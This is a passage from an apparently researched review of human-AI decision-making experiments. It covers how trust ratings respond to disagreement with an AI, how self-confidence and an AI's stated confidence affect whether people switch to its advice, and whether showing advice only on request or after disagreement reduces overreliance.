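Keeping some trust in an AI after a disagreement can reflect a sensible estimate of how likely it is to be right. In the pass-or-fail example, the AI was right in 63% of disagreements, so a teacher who dismissed its advice entirely would have been mistaken. Suppose the trainees treated the trust scale as a probability scale, with 1 meaning the AI was certainly wrong and 7 meaning it was certainly right. Ratings of 4.41 and 4.12 would then mean 57% and 52%, and the ratings of about 6 after a match would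 mean 82% to 84%. Nobody asked them to use the scale this way, but a careful person could well have given such ratings.

Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, treat trust as exactly this kind of estimate. In their model, it is the probability that the AI is right, given how hard the case seems:

trust = Σ P(AI right | difficulty) × P(difficulty | how hard the case seems),

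where the sum covers every possible level of difficulty. Say the teacher believes that the AI is right about 90% of easy pupils and 60% of hard ones. A pupil's record is confusing, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that this is a hard one. Her trust is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, before she has compared any answers. Since hard pupils also produce more disagreements, some of the trainees' lower trust may have been due to the pupils' records. Ding and colleagues report that their model predicted trust behaviour with 97.6% accuracy, though only for 21 people and with the assumption that everyone decides rationally.

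If the trainees were estimating probabilities, their trust should have fallen most when they were sure of their own answer, but the study didn't record how sure they were before they saw the advice.

Another possibility is that many of the disagreements were small. A teacher who enters 11 when the AI predicts 10 has little reason to distrust it, but may still count as disagreeing. The concurrent group's predictions were off by an average of 0.99 points when they differed from the AI's. If the AI's error on those pupils was also about one point, the two predictions can't have been more than about two points apart on average. Suppose three-quarters of the disagreements were near-misses that averaged 5 for trust, and the rest were large gaps that averaged 2.5. The overall average would be 4.4, even though people had little trust in the AI when it clearly contradicted them. Plotting trust against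 the size of the gap would show whether this happened.

Some of these people had probably also used the advice. A teacher in the concurrent group who would have predicted 13 on her own might see the AI's 10 and enter 11. Her final prediction differs from the AI's, but the AI moved it two points, so it would be odd for her to report no trust at all.

In the sequential group, average trust after disagreement also depends on whether the researchers compared the AI's grade with the person's initial or final grade. In a hypothetical set of ten initial disagreements, the person adopts the AI's grade in four and rates trust at 5.5, and keeps the original grade in the other six and rates trust at 4.1. The average would be about 4.7 if the researchers used the initial grades, but 4.1 if they used the final grades, because the four cases in which the person was persuaded would then count as agreement.

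### Rating habits and divided opinions

People may also choose a 4 because they have no opinion or because they avoid the ends of a scale. The trainees answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so 4 was the natural answer for someone who couldn't tell whether to trust the prediction. Researchers could check for this by including a few absurd predictions, such as a failing grade for an excellent pupil. If people still answered 3 or 4, ratings near the midpoint would be very weak evidence of trust.

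The standard deviations limit how far the average near 4 can reflect a split between trainees who trusted the AI fully and trainees who didn't trust it at all. If half the ratings had been 2 and half 6, the standard deviation would have been 2, but it was 1.30 in the concurrent group and 1.00 in the sequential group. There could still have been a distrustful minority. In the concurrent group, for example, a tenth of the ratings could have been 1 if the rest were close to 4.8. These limits apply to individual ratings only if Wang and colleagues calculated the standard deviations from them. If they averaged each person's ratings first, a person could have given many 2s and 6s without affecting the published figure.

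### Is a rating of about 4 moderate?

Wang and colleagues describe trust after disagreement as moderate, which is correct as a position on the scale but doesn't show that the trust was reasonable. Goroza and Miller (2025) quote Lee and See's definition of calibrated trust as "operator trust that matches system capability", so a rating can be judged only against what the system can do.

Whether the trainees trusted the AI the right amount depends on how accurate it was on the pupils they disagreed about. Its accuracy on all 25 pupils would be misleading, because an AI can be excellent overall and still be wrong in most disagreements with a better judge. If the AI's grade was closer to the truth in 60% of these disagreements, ratings slightly above the midpoint may have been about right. The same ratings would show far too much trust if the share was 15%, and far too little if it was 95%. The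 study doesn't report this share.

The large difference between trust after agreement and after disagreement isn't evidence of good calibration either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, buyers of used cars received AI advice whose parts sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, yet they found agreement reassuring. They received no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement didn't make the advice more accurate.

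### Disagreement is not a visible error

A person who disagrees with an AI knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. The best-known research on losing trust in algorithms is about what happens after people learn the true answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes smaller mistakes than they do.

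In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted business students' percentile rank among their classmates. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions together with the students' actual results. Others made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. The model's average error on those ten was 22 percentiles and the participants' was 27, but people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it.

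Dietvorst and colleagues also asked how much confidence people had in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. The timing of this question makes the figures useful here. By then, everyone had made ten predictions and seen the model's prediction after each, without learning who was right. Two people rarely pick the same percentile, and neither do a person and a model, so the control group had met plenty of disagreement but no visible errors. Its confidence was still at the midpoint. Confidence was clearly lower only in the groups that had seen the model's errors. (The ratings came after the choice of whose predictions to use, so some people may have adjusted them to justify that choice.)

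It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model when they learned it was typically off by more than 20 percentiles, but it was a mistake to prefer a worse forecaster. Across the five studies, 83% of people in the groups that saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing their own larger errors didn't consistently lower their confidence in themselves. People who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human.

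This aversion isn't a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and describe the earlier evidence for aversion as mixed. Dietvorst's first study also gave people an all-or-nothing choice, while the trainee teachers could adjust every grade. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts.

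Recent chatbot experiments separate disagreement from visible error more directly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. In every group, the assistant argued for the student's answer on two of the first four questions and against it on the other two, but it was right on all four in one group, two in another and none in the third. On the fifth, which the student had been unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer.

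In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each discussion, while the 128 students in the second did not. At the end, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life, from 1 to 7.

| Assistant on the first four questions | Rating with feedback | Rating without feedback | Switched on the fifth, with feedback | Switched on the fifth, without feedback |
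|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 4.5 | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 3.9 | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 | 61% | 89% |

Participants who got no feedback gave an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row a rating of 3.9, not clearly different from the 4.5 for one that had always been right. The 3.9 is close to the trainees' ratings after disagreement, so people can give a middling rating to an AI that deserves almost no trust. Even students who had seen every error gave an average rating of 2.5, not 1, which suggests that people seldom use the bottom of such scales.

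These two experiments took place at different times, but a third, with 420 students, randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. This time the assistant argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in. With feedback, 67% of students gave up that answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

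The lack of feedback could therefore well explain the trainees' ratings. People can still notice some errors without it. In the first discussion of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about these questions. The results may not apply to the trainees' random forest, which only predicted a grade, because a chatbot can argue for its answer.

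### How trust changes over a series of decisions

Trust often starts fairly high and falls when people see the AI make errors. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students relied on the assistant from the first discussion, although the researchers had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. Without feedback, the students' reliance showed no systematic change.

A simple learning rule shows why trust can fall faster than it rises. After each case, a person moves their estimate of the AI's accuracy part of the way towards the latest result:

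new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate).

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and Ding and colleagues use an approximation of it. Suppose the teacher's estimate is 0.8 and α is 0.2. One error lowers the estimate to 0.64, while one correct prediction would have raised it only to 0.84. After the error, she needs three correct predictions in a row to get back above 0.8. This is fair to an AI that is right 80% of the time, because it makes four correct predictions for every error on average, so the gains and losses balance.

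Without feedback, a user doesn't find out whether the AI's advice was right. If she counts agreement with her own judgment as a success for the AI and disagreement as a failure, her estimate of its accuracy will drift towards the rate of agreement, which can be well below its true accuracy.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied how trust changes when people learn the correct answer after each decision. In their experiment, 245 people judged whether each of 20 others earned more than $50,000, with advice from an AI that was right in 15 of the 20 cases. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states and may move between them after each case. They labelled three states low, medium and high trust according to how likely people in each were to accept the advice,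 so "trust" here is inferred from behaviour rather than rated by participants.

In the model, when people in the low-trust and medium-trust states rejected the AI's advice, their later trust depended on whether the advice turned out to be right. Those in the low-trust state were about 12 percentage points more likely to move up if the AI was right than if it was wrong, and those in the medium-trust state were 9 points less likely to move down. People in the high-trust state hardly reacted to the result when they had rejected the advice, but when they had accepted it, they were 15 points more likely to leave that state if it was wrong than if it was right.

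Li and colleagues estimate that people in the low state who had accepted the advice were 19 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice was right than if it was wrong, which makes little sense. They give no uncertainty intervals for these differences, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. They also warn that the model may not apply where people get no immediate feedback, as in the trainees' task.

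Trust can recover after an error, but often only in part. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on two construction tasks. In the first, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot delivered materials successfully and fell to 57.0 when it failed. After the robot apologised and showed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.8, recovering 38% of the loss. These averages don't show how much trust would have come back without the apology.

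The trainees' averages of 4.41 and 4.12 combine disagreements from all 25 rounds, so they can't show whether trainees lost trust in the AI or regained it. Wang and colleagues could check for both by looking only at pupils on whom a trainee and the AI agreed, and comparing the trust ratings that came just after a disagreement with those that came just after another agreement. If ratings returned to about 6 at once, people were probably judging each prediction separately, and disagreement had little effect on their general trust in the AI. If ratings stayed lower for several pupils, the disagreements had changed people's view of the AI itself. The researchers could then show the actual grades to a random half of the participants to measure how much more trust people lose when they can see that the AI was wrong.

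## Do trust, self-confidence or the AI's stated confidence decide whether advice is followed?

When the teacher and the AI disagree about a pupil, she may switch to its answer because she trusts it, because she doubts her own, or because the AI displays a high probability of being right. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong and colleagues, 2022) argued that people's self-confidence matters more than their trust in the AI. Newer experiments support this, but they also show that the AI's stated confidence has a large effect. Chong and colleagues did not show their participants the AI's confidence.

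Those participants learned after each task whether they had been right. According to the summary in *As Confidence Aligns*, success raised their self-confidence and failure lowered it. When the AI became less accurate, people made more mistakes with its help and lost confidence in themselves. They also accepted more advice when their self-confidence was low. These findings imply that people could come to rely more on an AI as it gets worse.

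### Self-confidence before the advice

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 master's students to pick the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. The students rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. In 206 disagreements, they adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right.

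The researchers had not planned this analysis, and 27 people is a small sample, but a larger experiment found the same pattern. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants answered on a slider from −100 to 100, and the distance from zero measured their self-confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and its stated accuracy, which the researchers randomly set at 51% or 80%. The table shows how often people switched when they disagreed with the AI.

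| Self-confidence | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% | 23.2% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |
| All | 26.9% | 36.3% | 31.7% |

The gap in switching rates between people with low and high self-confidence (19 percentage points) was about twice the gap between the two stated accuracies (9 points). However, only the stated accuracy was randomly assigned, so self-confidence may be correlated with other things that affect switching, such as how difficult the summary was or how stubborn the reader was. The size of each gap also depends on the values compared, and stated accuracies of 51% and 99% might have produced a larger one. The stated accuracy made a clear difference only to confident people. Unsure people switched in about 40% of disagreements even when the AI's stated accuracy was little better than chance.

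Neither experiment shows that confident people were right to keep their answers. Suppose the teacher feels sure about 50 of her 100 pupils and unsure about the rest, and the AI is right about 80% of each group. She keeps her answer when she feels sure and copies the AI's when she doesn't. If she is right about 45 of the pupils she feels sure about and 25 of the others, she ends with 45 + 40 = 85 right answers. If she is right about 35 in each group, she ends with 35 + 40 = 75, five fewer than if she had copied the AI throughout. Her self-confidence predicts every switch in both cases, but it helps her only if she is more accurate when she feels sure than when she feels unsure.

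There is some evidence that self-confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Before working with an AI, participants in *As Confidence Aligns* who had higher average self-confidence were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17, or about 3% of shared variation). But this correlation compares different people, and each person may still have felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

### Trust

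In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions. They placed each lesion on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then move their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong about five randomly chosen images. The dermatologists then filled in a five-item questionnaire about their trust in the system.

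Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far the doctors moved towards the advice, close to the 6% that Spillner and colleagues found among lay people. Doctors with more trust corrected more of their wrong judgements when the advice was right, but also gave up more right judgements when it was wrong. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two rates. Its test statistics imply about 5.9% and 4.4%, so the larger figures are probably correlations (0.24 and 0.21) written as percentages.

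The doctors made little use of the advice, whatever their level of trust. They corrected only 139 of the 1,384 wrong judgements where the advice was right (10.0%), and kept 487 of the 569 right judgements where the advice was wrong (85.6%). Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI would have given 79%. A general increase in trust would probably have improved their decisions, but also increased overreliance. The scoring missed some smaller movements because a judgement counted as right only if it lay clearly on the correct side of the scale. For example, a doctor who moved from 35 to 58 on a malignant lesion had used the advice, but this did not count as correcting the answer.

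Küper and colleagues expected trust to matter more for doctors who were unsure of their first judgement, but found no sign of this when they measured confidence by the slider's distance from the middle. Doctors with a stronger general tendency to trust technology reported more trust in the system and relied on it more. This lends some support to Wang and colleagues' use of that disposition to explain trust after disagreement. More experienced doctors reported less trust and relied on the AI less. Doctors rated their trust after seeing all 24 images, so those who often disagreed with the AI and ignored it may have reported low trust for that reason. The 5.8% may therefore partly reflect an effect of the decisions on trust.

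### What calibrated AI confidence looks like

Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 pupils. It shows 90% confidence for 60 of the 100 and is right about 54 of those. It shows 65% confidence for the other 40 and is right about 26. Its confidence is calibrated because both percentages match how often it is right.

Suppose the teacher is right about 70% of each group, knows this, and believes the confidence figures the AI displays. She follows the AI when its figure is above 70% and otherwise keeps her own answer. The table shows how well she does if the AI's predictions stay the same and only the displayed figures change.

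| AI's display | For the 60 pupils | For the 40 pupils | Teacher's final right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, two figures | 90% | 65% | 54 + 28 = 82 |
| Calibrated, one figure | 80% | 80% | 54 + 26 = 80 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 85% | 54 + 26 = 80 |
| Underconfident | 65% | 50% | 42 + 28 = 70 |

With the overconfident display, she gets two fewer answers right because she follows the AI on pupils she judges better herself. With the underconfident display, she gets twelve fewer right because she ignores an AI that is more accurate than she is. A single figure of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use it to choose between cases. To do better than copying the AI, she needs figures that are higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

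### Responses to overconfident and underconfident AI

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the confidence an AI displayed and measured the effect on people. Their 126 participants judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for a random third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

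| Average AI confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 |

A 20-point change in the displayed confidence changed behaviour by 29 points, but reported trust did not differ clearly between the groups, whether the question was about the AI's predictions, its confidence scores or its overall capability. Participants rated their trust after ten practice photographs, before the 30 on which their behaviour was measured. They received no feedback, so they had little chance to notice that the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident.

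In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li, Yang and colleagues told people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised a miscalibrated AI. People with the overconfident AI switched to its answer less often than in the first experiment (46.1%, down from 69.6%), so they accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not clearly larger than in the first experiment.

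The warning failed differently for the underconfident AI. Someone who learns that the displayed probabilities are too low should rely on the AI more, but the switch rate was 44.9%, not clearly above the earlier 40.5%. Trust in the AI's predictions was lower than in the first experiment (4.42 against 4.99 out of 7). It was also lower than in the calibrated group of the same experiment, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups. People apparently took the inaccurate confidence figures as a reason to doubt the answers too.

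In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) varied how well an AI's stated confidence matched its correctness from puzzle to puzzle. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five options, and advice from a simulated AI that answered about half of them correctly. The AI labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with appropriate labels and by 2 points on the seven with misleading ones.

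Participants were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice when the AI's stated confidence was high, and they seldom accepted right advice when it was low. They also rated confident advice as more useful (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). They rated advice as slightly more useful when the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, although nobody had told them which labels to believe.

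Fregosi and colleagues call the eight puzzles calibrated, but calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A well-calibrated AI might get nine out of ten high-confidence answers right, yet this experiment would still count the wrong one as miscalibrated. The result is better understood as a comparison between helpful and misleading confidence labels. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the two sets of puzzles may account for part of the 18-point gap. The direction of the effect is very plausible, but its size may not apply to a real AI, whose confidence would rarely mislead so consistently.

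Making an AI appear more confident than it should be can improve people's accuracy, according to *Uncalibrated models can improve human-AI collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), which Fregosi and colleagues cite. This could happen when people give good advice too little weight, as the dermatologists did. But exaggerated confidence would also make wrong advice harder to resist, and users who discovered the exaggeration might lose trust in the AI's answers, as participants did in the second city experiment.

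### Probabilities or explanations?

People can also judge advice by its reasons. Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments to compare these kinds of support. Each experiment had 20 students per condition and used an AI that answered six of ten problems correctly.

In the first, 100 students solved visual puzzles. Those without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and those with AI between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students did about as well seeing only the AI's answer as they did seeing it with a written explanation, a heatmap of influential areas or a probability for each option. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations, but the evidence for any difference between the types of support was borderline (p = .055).

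The second experiment used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, and here explanations helped a great deal.

| What 80 students saw | Accuracy | Agreed with right advice | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

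Only the group with AI explanations did better than the AI alone (60%). It followed more of the right advice and resisted more of the wrong advice, which a general increase in trust wouldn't achieve. Trust ratings did not clearly differ between the three groups that gave them.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem, but that readers have to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The quality of the probabilities may matter as much. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were little help in spotting errors. The prompt for the explanations asked for a sentence or two about every option, which may have helped students see why another answer was better. Because the set had only four wrong answers, one unusually revealing explanation could have greatly affected the result.

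On the visual puzzles, the students didn't make full use of the probabilities they saw. The researchers applied a simple rule to that group's answers. It accepted the AI's answer if its probability was more than ten points above the next option's, and otherwise kept the student's. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students.

### The AI's confidence changes the person's

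People's self-confidence moves towards the AI's stated confidence, so the two are not independent influences. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people predicted whether others earned more than $50,000. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. People's average self-confidence moved closer to this figure while they worked with the AI, and stayed closer afterwards than at the start. The shift was weaker among people who received feedback on each answer.

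Among the 90 people who received the AI's answer as advice, the average gap between their confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 percentage points before they saw the advice on each case to 3.0 points afterwards. Much of that change was reasonable, because the AI was right 80% of the time and about 88% of their final decisions agreed with it, which made a final confidence near 80% about right.

Becoming surer of answers they had reached alone was less reasonable, because people were right only 64% of the time without help. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's stated confidence made them more overconfident. The weak link between self-confidence and accuracy almost disappeared (r = 0.06 during the AI stage and 0.03 after it). Among people who received advice, those with less accurate self-confidence tended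 to reject more correct advice and have lower final accuracy, though these correlations were modest (0.34 and −0.22).

When the AI displays high confidence, it may therefore affect reliance in two opposite ways. The teacher becomes more likely to accept its current advice, but if she also becomes surer of her own judgements, she may reject more of its advice about later pupils. No experiment described here separates these two effects.

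### Attempts to change self-confidence

If unsure people follow advice more, a designer could try to influence how much people rely on it by raising or lowering their self-confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues call this self-confidence shaping and estimate that it could improve the joint performance of a person and an AI by nearly 50%. They didn't test the effect of changing anyone's confidence. They based the estimate on how often confident and unsure people accepted advice, and assumed that someone whose confidence changed would behave exactly like people who already had that level of confidence.

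It also assumes perfect control over people's confidence. To reduce both kinds of error, the system would have to lower their confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong. A system that could always detect the AI's errors could correct its answers instead. A real system could at best use signs that the AI is likely to be wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

Some steps towards an intervention seem possible. Simple models predicted whether a person's self-confidence on a case was high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary without changing the facts, and found that tone was related to self-confidence. But a positive summary may also make a rise in the share price seem more likely, so changing the tone could bias the person's prediction.

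A safer aim is to make self-confidence more accurate instead of raising or lowering it. *Are You Really Sure?* tested rewards, real-time feedback and prompts to reconsider as ways to do this. To get feedback, the teacher could practise on last year's pupils, recording how sure she is before she sees each final grade.

### Confidence and correctness after advice

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports a 2026 experiment that measured students' confidence before and after advice from ChatGPT. The 342 students answered 24 questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims. One randomly assigned group worked alone, and another consulted ChatGPT after each initial judgement. The third group consulted it and then answered three short questions about their own reason for the answer, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence, and what would make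 them reject its recommendation.

| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before (0–100) | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Confidence after (0–100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Final accuracy | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

The group that finished most confident agreed with far more wrong advice than the group that reflected, and it was not the most accurate. Among students who used ChatGPT, those with higher final confidence agreed with it more often (r = 0.36) and accepted more of its errors (r = 0.29).

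People who are more confident before they see advice show the opposite pattern and switch less. Confidence reported after advice, like the trainee teachers' ratings, partly reflects the advice.

However, the student experiment's figures conflict. ChatGPT was right 66.3% of the time in the group without reflection, and those students' final answers reportedly matched its advice 59% of the time. If they also accepted 62.4% of its wrong advice, they could have answered at most 51% of the questions correctly, but the paper reports 72.4%. The figures for the reflection group conflict in the same way. Unless the paper calculated these averages over different sets of answers, at least one of them is wrong. The reduction in overreliance is plausible, but the raw data or another experiment would need to confirm it.

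### Following advice and following it correctly

Of the three factors, a person's self-confidence before seeing the advice is the best-supported predictor of whether they will switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it. Chong and colleagues were probably right to rank it above trust, which explained only about 6% of the variation in reliance among both doctors and lay people. There is stronger evidence that the AI's stated confidence causes switching, because researchers assigned it at random and people switched more when it was higher. No experiment here varied self-confidence and AI confidence over comparable ranges, so it is unclear which has the larger effect.

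The level of trust, self-confidence or stated AI confidence does not by itself predict whether people use advice correctly. Acceptance of both right and wrong advice rose with trust, and with the AI's stated confidence when that confidence was too high. People follow advice correctly when differences in their own confidence or the AI's match real differences in accuracy. The clearest evidence is the gap between 20 points and 2 points in the logic puzzles, where the same people used helpful and misleading labels. The teacher can check both kinds of confidence against last year's grades by counting how often she was right when she felt sure and how often the AI was right when it displayed 90%.

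## Can showing advice selectively reduce overreliance?

Wrong advice can't mislead someone who never sees it, so showing less advice might reduce overreliance. A system could wait until the teacher asks for a prediction, show it only when it contradicts hers, or decide case by case. In the most direct tests so far, people who saw advice only on request or only after disagreement did not make clearly more accurate decisions than people who saw concurrent advice. Those who saw it only after disagreement also ended up agreeing with more of the AI's errors. Methods that adapt to the case or the user look more promising, but they need information that many workplaces don't have.

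### Advice on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments on a task like a border officer's passport check. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. A face-recognition model judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, making three errors in each block of 40. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often, and they received no feedback.

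In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs they saw the AI's prediction beside the faces (concurrent advice), and for the other half they could press a key to see it (on-request advice). They pressed the key in 26.5% of trials. Overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the two (p = .255), because the gains and losses from withholding advice roughly cancelled out. The table shows the odds of a right answer with on-request advice divided by the odds with concurrent advice, so 1 means no difference.

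| On-request trials | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked for the prediction | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Person did not ask | 0.72 | 1.95 |

Only the 0.74 could easily be due to chance. People who didn't ask avoided the AI's errors but also missed its corrections. People who asked followed correct advice more often than they did when the advice was on the screen from the start, probably because they asked when they were unsure. They were no better at resisting wrong advice. Since people chose when to ask, the rows also compare different kinds of trial. The statistical model accounts for some faces being harder to match than others, but not for a person being unusually unsure about a particular pair.

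Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance in their meal experiment, but they pooled the results for a button that requests advice with those for two other designs. Here, the button alone did not clearly reduce overreliance. People with the button were somewhat more accurate on the pairs the AI got wrong, but each person saw only six such pairs per condition, too few to show whether the button helped.

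In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's prediction, and the button instead revealed a similarity score for the two faces. They asked for the score in 12.6% of trials, more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). Making the score available on request made no clear difference to accuracy. In trials where the AI was right, people did worse when they asked for the score than when it was on the screen from the start. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for a prediction when they were undecided, but asked for a similarity score when they already doubted the prediction, and that a percentage alone gave them little reason to drop a mistaken doubt.

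People may also ask for information too rarely. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compared participants' requests for information with the choices of a learned policy that decided when to show it. Participants asked on fewer items than the policy would have chosen, and often on different ones. But the policy did not significantly raise accuracy in a study where people classified emails, so the mismatch doesn't prove that people chose badly.

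### Advice only after disagreement

The 86 participants in the third face-matching experiment didn't have this choice. They judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 with advice that appeared only if it contradicted their initial judgement. They knew this rule, and the researchers had told them that a contradiction didn't necessarily mean they were wrong. They could change their answer after a contradiction.

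They switched their answer in 43.6% of the cases where the AI contradicted them, and their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. Accuracy was clearly higher with either kind of advice than with no advice, but did not differ clearly between the two kinds. Because there were only two possible answers, every final error meant either rejecting a correct prediction or agreeing with a wrong one.

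| Share of all decisions | Concurrent advice | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right prediction | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong prediction they saw | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake and saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| Agreed with a wrong prediction, seen or unseen | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The fall from 2.12% to 0.90% is not a like-for-like measure of overreliance, because the 2.12% includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI, while the 0.90% counts only right answers that people gave up. The figure comparable to 2.12% is 2.82%, and people were significantly less accurate on the AI's errors when they saw advice only after disagreement.

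The initial judgements suggest that this happened because a visible contradiction made the AI more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong. People initially made the same mistake as the AI in 25.6% of the cases it got wrong. If the rate without advice would have been the same in the concurrent condition, the advice there misled people in only about 4% of the cases they would otherwise have got right. After an explicit contradiction, people gave up 16% of their right answers. They also corrected 59% of their wrong answers, compared with an estimated 43% under concurrent advice.

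Kokje and colleagues conclude that people followed advice less in this condition, although they acknowledge that agreement was higher when initial matches were included. The estimates for wrong advice are rough because they are based on nine face pairs.

People still used the contradictions well. For every 1,000 decisions, the AI contradicted the person about 154 times and was right in 98 of them. On the second look, people corrected 58 mistakes and introduced 9, which raised accuracy from about 88.3% to 93.2%. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted it. But when they corrected their own mistakes, they were no more confident than when they ended up wrong.

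### Silence after agreement

Disagreement with the AI can prompt a person to reconsider, but the two don't disagree when they make the same mistake. This happened in 19 of every 1,000 decisions and accounted for more than a quarter of all remaining errors. If their errors had been independent, it would have happened in only about 9 of every 1,000, so the person and the AI evidently tended to get the same faces wrong.

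Treating the absence of advice as reassuring was still reasonable, because 97.7% of the initial matches were right. Someone who rechecked them all would have found about one error in every 44 pairs. The absence of advice is less reassuring when the person and the AI are less accurate or share more mistakes. The pass-or-fail teacher, for example, was wrong about 15 of the 80 pupils on whom she and the AI agreed.

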